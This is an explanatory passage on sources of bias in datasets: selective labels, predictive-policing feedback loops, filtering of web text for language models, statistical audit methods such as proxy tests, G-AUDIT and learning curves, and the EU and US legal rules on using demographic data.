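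Choosing text by popularity has a similar effect. To train GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI collected web pages that had received at least three upvotes on the discussion site Reddit, where 71% of users were men in 2016. OpenAI had not released the dataset, so Gururangan and colleagues examined a public replica. They found that 1% of its web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common sites were mainly British and American news outlets.

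### Outcomes recorded only for some people

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Researchers call these recorded outcomes selective labels, because an earlier decision determines who has one. Even a complete record of past loans can therefore misrepresent the applicants on whom the lender will use the model.

Suppose 1,000 people with no credit history apply for loans. A loan officer interviews them and approves the 300 who seem most reliable, and 270 of those repay. The lender's file records repayment only for approved applicants, so the repayment rate for people without a credit history is 90% in the file. If 420 of the other 700 would have repaid, the true rate for all 1,000 is 69%. The file doesn't include the interviews, so a model trained on it will predict a 90% repayment rate for all applicants without a credit history.

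Prejudice against a group can make it look better in such a file. If the officer demands more evidence of reliability from women than from men, the women who get loans will repay more often. Women will then look like safer borrowers, even though the officer turned away women who would have repaid. A developer who looked only at recorded repayment could conclude that the officer had favoured women.

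The inclusion formula also works with outcomes in place of groups. If half of all applicants would repay, and the lender approves 80% of those who would and 20% of those who would not, repayers will make up 80% of the file. A developer can correct this if the lender chose using only facts in the file and approved some applicants with each set of recorded facts. Applicants with the same facts then have the same chance of repaying whether or not they got a loan, so the outcomes of those approved can stand in for the outcomes of those refused. If the lender also relied on an interview, the file does not contain enough information for this correction.

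Police records have a similar gap, because they include only crimes that somebody reported or an officer noticed. If two districts each have 1,000 drug offences, and police detect 6% of them in the first and 2% in the second, the records will show 60 offences in the first and 20 in the second. A model trained on those records will predict three times as much drug crime in the first district.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated predictive policing by running 2010 police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, through an algorithm published by the makers of PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction product. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as in other areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Estimated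 drug use, however, was similar across racial groups and slightly higher among white residents. If police had followed the algorithm's predictions, they would have targeted Black people about twice as often as white people, according to the American Mathematical Society.

That first simulation assumed that extra patrols would not lead to extra arrests. Lum and Isaac then added some arrests in the places the algorithm had picked. These arrests entered the records, and the algorithm used them to direct still more attention to the same places.

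The Markup (2021) notes that the simulation did not use PredPol's actual predictions. The company told Mic that it did not predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts had chosen the hot spots. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but the analysts may have relied on equally skewed records. The Oakland study is best taken as showing what an algorithm can do with selectively recorded crimes, rather than as measuring PredPol's effect.

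Suresh and Guttag cite a 2018 analysis by Ensign and others of how such a loop develops over time. It represents police records as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each district. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the district of that colour. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the two districts have equal crime but one starts with 60% of the balls. It receives 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new balls, so its lead does not tend to shrink. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, its share of the balls gradually rises towards 100%, and eventually nearly all the patrols go there.

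The remedy that Ensign and others propose is to discount crimes found in heavily patrolled places. After finding a crime, the police add a ball only with a probability equal to the other district's share of the urn. With shares a and b and crime rates c<sub>a</sub> and c<sub>b</sub>, the daily chances of a new ball are

a × c<sub>a</sub> × b for one district and b × c<sub>b</sub> × a for the other.

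The product a × b appears in both, so on average new balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates alone. The method requires records of both where police patrolled and what they found.

### What web crawls and filters discard

Developers of language models usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its coverage is uneven even before anyone filters it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, an English dataset that Google researchers made from the April 2019 crawl. In a sample of its pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures exaggerate the gap to an unknown extent, because many websites use servers abroad.

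Website owners can also refuse access to crawlers, including those of Common Crawl, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A dataset that respects these refusals leaves out the site itself but can still contain passages that other websites have quoted. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found *New York Times* passages in a compliant dataset for this reason.

Filtering then removes most of what the crawler collected. DCLM-Baseline is a public training set whose makers deleted duplicates and used a classifier to select high-quality pages. Only 2.1% of the original text survives the whole process, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). If one kind of writing survived at half the usual rate, its share of the training set would be roughly half its share of the crawl, as in the survey example.

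Some filters reject whole websites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains meant to remove fraudulent and adult sites. The dataset's makers had to correct for commonly used lists that also included popular blogging platforms, where many people without their own website publish.

Another filter, used to build the C4 dataset, deleted any page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each page was in, and compared the dataset with and without this filter. The filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. In a sample of the deleted pages, only 31% were largely sexual, and the rest included medical, legal and political text.

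Dodge and colleagues found that, of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to get a page deleted. They read a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. The list mostly removed what its makers intended, but it also removed pages on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

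The finished C4 contained only 0.07% African American English. Judging from the removal rates, the figure would have been about 0.11% without the blocklist, so most of the shortage must have arisen earlier, in the crawl or in other filters. Part of it may be measurement error, because the dialect model was trained on tweets, which differ from long web pages. One possible earlier cause is C4's language filter, which kept a page only if a program gave it at least a 99% probability of being in English.

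Quality filters leave people out less obviously. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas.

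Each of these effects was small. With other factors held equal, schools in areas with double the house prices had average scores about one percentage point higher. All the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools. An individual article's subject affected its score much more. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. The classifier also gave similar scores to news from factually reliable and unreliable outlets, so it was evidently not measuring accuracy.

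The evidence on filters newer than GPT-3's is less direct. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the current filtering process and concludes that it still removes text in minority dialects and in languages with little text online. Programs that identify languages are unreliable for these dialects and languages. Many developers also filter by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A model trained on little text in a dialect will predict that dialect badly, so the filter will treat ordinary writing in it as poor text.

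Filtering rules written for English can also do harm when applied to other languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual training set, tuned several filters separately for each language, including limits on average word length and on lines without final punctuation. It tested several ways of setting these limits and excluded any combination in which a single filter would remove more than 75% of the text in at least one language.

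Strict filtering can improve average performance. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German language models trained repeatedly on a small, carefully filtered dataset did better than models trained once on a larger, less filtered one. The researchers expect this to hold in other languages because they selected for qualities such as coherence and clear explanation, but they tested only German. A model can also score better on average while doing worse on dialects that make up little of the test, for the same reason that model B won in the survey example.

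Other recent work suggests that developers could filter less strictly. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filters are useful mainly for removing bad data, and that small "high-quality" collections lack the diversity needed for pre-training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* also found that models could tolerate a surprising amount of low-quality text.

For small languages, it is hard to tell bad data from unusual data. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes this problem in speech recordings in Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. The developers removed faulty transcripts but warn that excessive filtering can also erase dialects, rare words and speech that switches between languages. They recommend that native speakers review doubtful recordings, since an automatic rule may not distinguish an unfamiliar dialect from a mistake.

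## Examining a dataset for both kinds of bias

Some signs of bias in a dataset come out of a calculation on the file, while others emerge only from knowing how people made it. An examination needs both, and this order works well:

1. Record where the data came from and who decided each label.
2. Fix the use population.
3. Compare each group's share of the records with its share of that population.
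4. Count the records for each combination of groups.
5. Compare base rates.
6. Test whether the other features reveal group membership.
7. Train a trial model and compare its errors by group.

Each group's share and number of records show whether it is under-represented. Differences in base rates between groups can point to historical or measurement bias but can't establish either. In the invented example below, a lender has 1,000 loan records and wants to know how well they serve a minority that makes up 12% of the people who will apply.

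### Where the records came from

The lender should record who collected the data, when and for what purpose, and count each group before and after every exclusion. Suppose it began with 1,100 records, 90 of them from minority borrowers, and then deleted the records of everyone without a credit history. This removed 40 minority borrowers and 60 of the other 1,010, so the minority's share fell from 8.2% to 5%. That routine cleaning step caused nearly half of the shortfall, and the lender can reverse it.

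The lender also needs to note what the label stands for. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average, that definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they outperform their colleagues in other ways. The attendance records could be accurate, so checking them for mistakes would not reveal the problem.

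Several standards set out what a dataset's documentation should cover. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes a list of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, labelling, intended uses and upkeep. STANDING Together, an international project on health data, asks dataset publishers to report which groups a dataset covers, which are missing and why. It also asks developers who use the dataset to check how their models perform for the groups at risk. In *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets*, Galanty, Luitse and colleagues (2024) used a tool called BEAMRAD to judge how well public medical datasets are documented.

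A datasheet's reliability depends on its writer's honesty and knowledge. Still, an honest datasheet for St George's would have stated that the labels were the assessors' own decisions, and readers would have learned more about the risk of bias from that than from any statistic computed from the file.

### Group shares and combinations

The representation ratio is a group's share of the records divided by its share of the use population. For the lender's minority it is

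5% / 12% = 0.42,

so the file holds fewer than half as many minority borrowers as a proportional sample would. Chance can't explain this. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would include about 120 from the minority, give or take 20, and the lender has 50. Allowing for chance in the sample, the ratio lies between about 0.30 and 0.53.

That range assumes the 12% is exact. If the lender knows only that the minority will make up between 9% and 15% of applicants, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.56, before accounting for sampling error. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* likewise warns that comparing a whole dataset with its target population requires a good estimate of that population. The national census is often a poor benchmark for a lender because loan applicants differ from the general population.

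A dataset with balanced totals can still have too few records for a particular combination of groups. Suppose the lender's 50 minority records come from 44 men and 6 women, and the other 950 from 456 men and 494 women. The file has 500 men and 500 women. But if half of the minority's applicants are women, minority women make up 6% of the use population and only 0.6% of the records, a ratio of 0.1. With only six records, the lender can learn almost nothing about how a model treats minority women. Even if the model made no mistakes on those six, its true error rate for minority women could be as high as 39%.

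Splitting the data further soon leaves too few records in each group. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so a file of 1,000 records has an average of 25 for each. Sony designed its FHIBE dataset for such comparisons, yet it had a median of nine images per combination. A developer therefore has to choose the combinations that matter most before looking at the results.

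The same pathology recommendations help to distinguish expected differences between subsets from faults in the collection. Diagnoses may well vary with patients' age, but the make of slide scanner should not, so it would be a fault if older patients' slides came mainly from one scanner.

### Base rates

Suppose 15 of the 50 minority borrowers have the label "good borrower", compared with 475 of the other 950. The base rates are then 30% and 50%. The 20-point gap has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 6.7 points, so it is very probably not due to sampling chance alone, though its true size could be anywhere from about 7 to 33 points.

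The calculation does not show whether the gap comes from past injustice or from misrecording or a prejudiced decision. To find out, the lender has to trace the records to their origin or obtain outside evidence. A gap of zero does not rule out bias, because selective approval can make a group that faced stricter requirements look as reliable as everyone else.

### Testing for proxies

A proxy test measures how well the other features predict the sensitive attribute. The lender removes the sensitive attribute and the loan label from the table, then trains a model to predict group membership from the remaining features. It should evaluate the model only on records not used in training. When there are few records, cross-validation works best. The lender divides the file into, say, five parts, trains on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats until every record has a prediction.

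Accuracy is a misleading score here, because a model that placed nobody in the minority would be right 95% of the time. A better measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen minority member a higher score than a randomly chosen person from outside the minority. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The lender might get these results:

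| Features used to predict group membership | AUC |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.86 |
| Postcode only | 0.81 |
| All features except postcode | 0.74 |
| Loan amount only | 0.53 |

Postcode is the strongest single proxy, but the other features together still reveal a good deal about group membership, so deleting just the sensitive attribute or the most obvious proxy seldom removes that information. The result for loan amount means little, because with 50 minority records a feature unrelated to group membership would often give an AUC anywhere between 0.42 and 0.58. A low AUC also depends on the model, since a simple model may miss a combination of features that a stronger one would use.

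A high AUC does not prove a fault. Income, for example, may predict a person's sex and still be something a lender legitimately needs to know. To see which features could distort a model, a developer also has to check how each feature relates to the label.

### The Johns Hopkins and FDA tool

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built G-AUDIT, a tool that measures both connections, and described it in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025). ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the study's formal publication in July.

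Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic often puts a ruler in the picture to track a tumour's growth, and the two clinics use different cameras. A model could learn to associate the ruler and the cancer clinic's camera with cancer, then fail when a patient sends in a phone photograph.

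For each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or an image's width, G-AUDIT computes two quantities. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. Its basis is mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about the label Y that comes from learning the attribute A:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the data themselves, as in a proxy test. An attribute with high utility and high detectability is a likely shortcut, because it helps to predict the label and a model can find it.

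If older patients have more malignant lesions, a model in the detectability test could guess age partly by recognising cancer, without finding any other trace of age in the image. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate age-predicting models on the malignant and the benign images. They do this only when the disease shapes the data. When the data determine the label, they keep the records together, because separating them by label could create a false association.

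They tested the tool on three kinds of data. The first was ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. The table gives their results, with scores adjusted for chance.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
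| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Drenkow and colleagues had resized every image to the same dimensions before the test, but a model could still predict the original height and width, which probably indicate the camera or clinic an image came from. To estimate the possible damage, they added an artificial mark to the images, varied how often it matched the diagnosis, and then tested models on images where the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark was as strongly associated with the diagnosis as the riskiest real attributes were, the diagnostic model's AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case because it assumes that the mark is fully visible and that its relationship to the diagnosis reverses completely.

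The second test used 5,201 passages from medical records in which doctors may have written about patients in a stigmatising way. For two of the three types of language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat patients of different races differently, because about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

In the third test, on 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. The tool's detectability scores agreed well with those from a separate method for finding the same attributes inside a trained model. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), had reliably detected nearly imperceptible artefacts in experiments with hundreds of trained models.

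G-AUDIT is good at finding unexpected shortcuts, but a clean result is weak evidence that a dataset represents every group well. Skin colour's utility of zero means that it did not help to predict malignancy in this dataset, but the dataset could still have too few patients with dark skin. Utility also averages over all the records, so it understates gaps that affect small groups. In the lender's file, group membership has a mutual information with the label of about 0.006 bits. If the minority made up half of the file, with the same base rates of 30% and 50%, the figure would be 0.030, five times as high. Like other tests of its kind, G-AUDIT also assumes that the recorded labels are correct.

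### Comparing errors by group

The final step is to train a trial model on the lender's records and measure its errors separately for each group. The overall error rate could hide a high rate in such a small group. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* cites a real case in which models for reading chest X-rays systematically missed disease in under-served patients.

Suppose the lender finds an error rate of 10% for both groups. An error rate e measured on n records has a standard error of

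√[ e × (1 − e) / n ].

A measured error rate of 10% has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points for the minority's 50 records and about 1 point for the other 950. The majority's true error rate is probably between 8% and 12%, but five errors in the minority's 50 records are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

So the lender has not shown that the model works equally well for both groups. If the minority's true error rate were 15%, a test of this size would detect the five-point gap only about one time in five. A measured gap of eight points could also be due to chance. To reduce the minority's standard error to 1 point, the lender would need about 900 minority records.

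The estimate would be even less precise if the lender set aside a fifth of the file for testing, because the test set would contain only ten minority records and the standard error would be 9.5 points. Cross-validation avoids this by testing on all 50 minority records. A false negative rate is also less precise because it uses only the 15 minority borrowers with a positive label, so a measured rate of 10% would have a standard error of 7.7 points.

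A permutation test can check whether a gap could be due to chance. The lender shuffles the group labels among the records thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data give a gap at least as large as the real one. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* used such a test on simulated patients with a built-in sex bias. One type of model had a gap of 0.256, which shuffling would match less than 1% of the time, while another had a gap of 0.055, which shuffling would match 57% of the time. The second result is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the data were known to be biased.

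A developer who tests 20 groups for gaps at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about one false alarm even if no real gaps exist. Choosing the groups in advance limits the temptation to report only those with striking results. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* makes choosing groups in advance a condition for any claim of fairness, along with explicit demographic labels and tests on outside data.

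### Learning curves

When a gap is real, the lender needs to know whether more records would close it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's expected error into three parts:

group's error = noise + bias + variance.

Imagine training the same algorithm on many random samples of the same size. Variance is the error that comes from predictions changing between samples. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error that arises when the typical prediction differs from the best possible one, usually because the model is too simple for the group. Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because people with identical recorded features have different labels. (For simple right-or-wrong errors, instability can help where the typical prediction is wrong, so Chen and colleagues count it as negative there.)

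The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in noise, bias and variance. Additional records of the same kind mainly reduce variance. A learning curve shows how far this can go. The lender trains on random subsets of the group's records, keeps everyone else's records and the test data the same, and averages several runs at each size. Chen and colleagues found that the errors of each group closely followed the curve

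error = α × n<sup>−β</sup> + δ,

where n is the number of training records from the group, α and β describe how fast the error falls, and δ is the floor that would remain with unlimited data.

The table shows two invented groups with 800 training records each. In both, β is 0.5, so quadrupling the number of records halves the part of the error above the floor.

| Training records from the group | Group A's error | Group B's error |
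|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 17% |
| 200 | 13% | 16% |
| 800 | 10.5% | 15.5% |
| 3,200 (predicted) | 9.25% | 15.25% |
| Unlimited (predicted) | 8% | 15% |

If everyone else's error is 8%, more data would eventually close group A's gap, but group B would still have a gap of seven points however many records the lender collected. The two groups look almost the same at 50 records, so a single measurement at that size would not have shown the difference.

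For group B, the lender should first try a more flexible model. If the error falls, the old model was too simple. If the error barely changes, the cause is probably poor features or inconsistent labels. Having a second person label some of the records independently can help show which. If the two people often disagree, the labels are probably the problem. If they mostly agree, that suggests the features lack something both people could see. To decide which features to add, Chen and colleagues look for clusters of similar people in which the gap in error between groups is largest. In intensive-care data, they found that accuracy in predicting death among cancer patients differed between groups by as much as 20%.

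They also prove that if two groups have different amounts of noise, a model can have equal expected errors for both only if the developer measures something new or accepts worse predictions than the features allow. Without new measurements, group B's lender could therefore equalize errors only by making more mistakes about other borrowers.

Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is often hard to estimate by extrapolation, because the curve is still falling at practical sample sizes. With only 50 minority records, chance variation would be larger than most of the differences in the table.

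### Why these tests miss a prejudiced label

A model can easily predict labels that are consistently prejudiced. If raters had rejected every woman, the error on the learning curve for women would drop to zero, and the model would appear to serve women best. Chen and colleagues accordingly say that correcting historical bias in labels is outside the scope of their method.

Inconsistent prejudice is more visible in the data. If only half of the raters were prejudiced and the file did not identify them, equally qualified women would get different labels and the curve would flatten at a high error, though careless raters would produce the same curve.

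The proxy test doesn't use the label, so it gives the same result whether or not the raters were fair. It shows only that a model could reproduce a prejudice if the labels contained one. Comparing base rates would reveal that the raters rejected all the women, but showing that the women were qualified would take evidence from outside the dataset.

Better coverage does not necessarily remove bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes AEquity, a measure from Mount Sinai of how readily an algorithm can learn from each group's data. Its developers note that a diverse dataset can still produce significant bias because of the chosen outcome, as happened when health systems used cost to represent need.

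### When the dataset lacks group labels

Every comparison so far requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many datasets don't record it. The most reliable remedy is to ask people, for the whole file or for a random sample. Otherwise auditors often infer the attribute. In American lending, a common method combines a person's surname with their address:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group).

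Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to the minority, and a member of the minority is three times as likely as anyone else to live in a certain area. Someone with that surname who lives in that area then has a 67% chance of belonging to the minority. This calculation assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group.

Errors in the inferred labels usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose 1,200 of 10,000 applicants belong to the minority, and the method identifies 80% of them but also mislabels 5% of everyone else as minority. It then places 1,400 people in the minority, 440 of them wrongly. If the model's true error rates are 20% for the minority and 10% for others, the audit will measure 16.9% and 10.3%. The measured gap is therefore 6.6 points instead of 10, and the minority's apparent share is 14% instead of 12%.

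This calculation assumes that mistakes about group membership are unrelated to the model's errors, which may not be true. A method that infers group membership from addresses will mostly find minority members who live in minority districts. If those people are also poorer and the model makes more errors for them, the audit could overstate the gap for the minority as a whole.

Inferring sex from photographs can be worse, because the errors are concentrated in particular groups. An auditor who labelled a dataset with the IBM program that *Gender Shades* tested would have counted about a third of the darker-skinned women as men, and so underestimated the number of women in it.

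Sometimes the inferred attribute is the more relevant one. A label derived from names is reasonable for studying whether selectors react to names, as with British medical school applicants, but it doesn't help in studying whether a disease looks different on darker skin.

### The law in Europe

European law treats several of the most useful attributes as special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Organisations generally need a specific legal ground to process these. Sex and age are not special categories, but ordinary data protection rules still apply to them.

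Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers, the organisations that develop these systems, must examine their data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. They must take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and must also identify gaps in the data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, suited to the place and setting where people will use the system and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 10 sets no minimum representation ratio, so a ratio of 0.42 is a reason to investigate but does not by itself establish a breach.

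The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept those requirements but postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

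The Omnibus also replaced Article 10(5) of the Act, which allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, so developers can already use it to prepare for the later duties. The extension creates no new obligation to look for bias.

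Under Article 4a the use of this data must be strictly necessary, a test that Europe's data protection bodies had advised keeping in January, according to the National Law Review. All of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use and applies strong security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
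- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not have worked.

Before starting the examination, the lender should therefore record why it cannot use less sensitive data. It should then run all the group comparisons it needs before the deletion date. The ban on access by other parties also seems to make it hard to give the labelled file to an outside auditor.

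A separate reform of data protection law is still under negotiation. In October 2026 the member states agreed a position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The changes were still at the planning stage in mid-November, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page that collects reports on the reform.

### The law in the United States

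American rules on collecting demographic data depend on the sector. Credit regulations generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions such as the monitoring of home loans. This is one reason auditors of other loans have relied on surnames and addresses.

Using group membership to measure a gap is legally safer than using it to correct one. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring model with a separate cutoff for each race would probably fall under that ban. The statute does not mention training data, and a developer could argue that reweighting past records is different because the finished model applies one rule to every applicant. An opponent could answer that the developer chose the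 weights by race to change who gets hired.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. An employer can take such a step because of race only if it has strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a group without adequate justification. The case concerned people who had already taken the exam, and the Court left employers more room to consider fairness while designing a test. That distinction favours correcting bias before training over changing applicants' results.

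An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact claims. The order cannot repeal the employment statute, so applicants can still bring their own claims. An employer may therefore be sued for ignoring a hiring gap or for using race to correct one. A careful record of the examination is useful in either case because it documents what the employer knew about the gap and its cause before choosing a correction.

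## Choosing a correction that fits the fault

In the lender's file, 50% of majority borrowers and 30% of minority borrowers are labeled "good borrower". A developer who believes that minority borrowers really did repay less often might leave the labels alone. One who believes that the records understate how reliable minority borrowers are might adjust the data until the two rates match. The file is compatible with both beliefs, so a developer has to choose between them on other grounds.

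### Two assumptions about recorded data

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) argues that nearly all methods for making algorithms fair depend on one of two assumptions, usually unstated. The paper distinguishes the quality that a decision should depend on from the record of that quality. For instance, a college may want students with grit, but it has only their scores on a questionnaire about grit.

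The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that records reflect people accurately. Under it, the recorded difference between any two people must be within a small amount, such as 0.01, of the true difference. The second, "we're all equal", is that the true quality has nearly the same distribution in every group, whatever the records show. Individuals within a group can still differ widely.

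If the records are accurate, a fair decision-maker treats people with similar records similarly, but if the groups are alike and only their records differ, a fair decision-maker gives the groups similar results overall, as demographic parity requires. Friedler and colleagues proved that each approach achieves its aim under its own assumption and gave counterexamples showing that it can fail under the other. They describe several pre-processing methods as attempts to reconstruct people's true qualities on the assumption that the groups are equal.

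Trusting the records makes the most sense when the record is the outcome itself, such as a repayment in the lender's own accounts, or when mistakes affect everyone alike. It is much riskier when one group faced closer scrutiny than others. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that if police arrest members of one group more often for the same crime, a model trained on arrests could lead to unjustifiably longer sentences for that group.

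Something similar may have happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a model to choose which childcare benefit recipients to audit. The system led to thousands of parents being falsely accused of fraud and disproportionately affected people without Dutch nationality. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, note that the training data relied heavily on tips from the public. They think it plausible that Dutch citizens reported foreigners more readily than they reported each other, though they do not show that this happened.

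Assuming that groups are equal is most justified when outside evidence supports it, as with the similar rates of drug use across racial groups in Oakland. Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral version of the assumption. The groups may really differ, but for reasons outside people's control, such as a poor neighbourhood school, and the college decides not to hold the difference against applicants. The mathematics is the same in both versions, but evidence could refute only the factual one, because the moral one is a judgement about what should count. Only the moral version can justify correcting historical bias in accurate records, because the lower wages and the defaults were real.

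Assuming equality can also hurt the people it is meant to help. If bad housing has made one group sicker, a model built on the assumption of equal health will give that group too little care. The assumption also doesn't identify which records are wrong. Favier and colleagues point out that, for the health-cost algorithm, a correction has to change the labels of the right patients, or it may move the data even further from the truth.

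Both assumptions can be false at once. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another could do a job well, but records distorted by prejudice show 60% and 30%. An employer who trusts the records will turn away 20 able people in every 100 from the second group. An employer who hires 55% of each group will turn away 5 able people in every 100 from the first group and hire 5 in every 100 from the second who can't do the job well.

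The right assumption also depends on what the decision is for. An exam score may be a good measure of what an applicant has learned by 18 but a bad measure of what they could have learned at a better school. A college can reasonably trust the score if it selects for attainment, but not if it wants to even out differences in class background.

### Missing people and mislabelled people

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, assume that the groups are equal and ask which remedies would recover the model that accurate data would have produced. In their setup, the data is accurate for the advantaged group but damaged for the disadvantaged group. They model the damage in two ways: either some people with positive labels are missing from the data, or everyone is present but some people who should have positive labels have negative ones.

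The benchmark is the most accurate classifier that the recorded features allow. Suppose that, because of noise, even this classifier misclassifies a third of people, and that it would accept half of a sample of 600 members of the disadvantaged group.

| | 300 people it would accept | 300 people it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate data | 200 positive, 100 negative | 100 positive, 200 negative |
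| Only a third of positives kept | 67 positive, 100 negative | 33 positive, 200 negative |
| A third of positives mislabelled | 133 positive, 167 negative | 67 positive, 233 negative |

With accurate data, accepting the first 300 people causes 100 errors and rejecting them causes 200, so a model that minimises error accepts them. When two-thirds of the positives are missing, accepting those who remain causes 100 errors and rejecting them causes only 67. When a third of the positives are mislabelled, accepting causes 167 errors and rejecting causes 133. In both cases the model rejects the whole group.

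The damaged data still preserve the ranking of people, and only the cutoff is in the wrong place. When positives are missing, 40% of the people whom the best classifier would accept have positive labels, compared with 14% of the others. When positives are mislabelled, the figures are 44% and 22%.

A developer can sometimes use the data to rule out one explanation. Favier and colleagues derive how each process changes a person's recorded chance of a positive label. If raters randomly mislabel a share ν of a group's positives, the recorded chance is 1 − ν times the true chance, so it can't exceed 1 − ν. If 95% of some type of applicant in the group have positive labels, then, sampling error aside, raters can have randomly mislabelled at most 5% of the group's positives. Missing positives instead multiply the odds of a positive label by a constant. This sets no such ceiling, because a type of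 applicant who always succeeds still has only positive labels.

### What reweighting can recover

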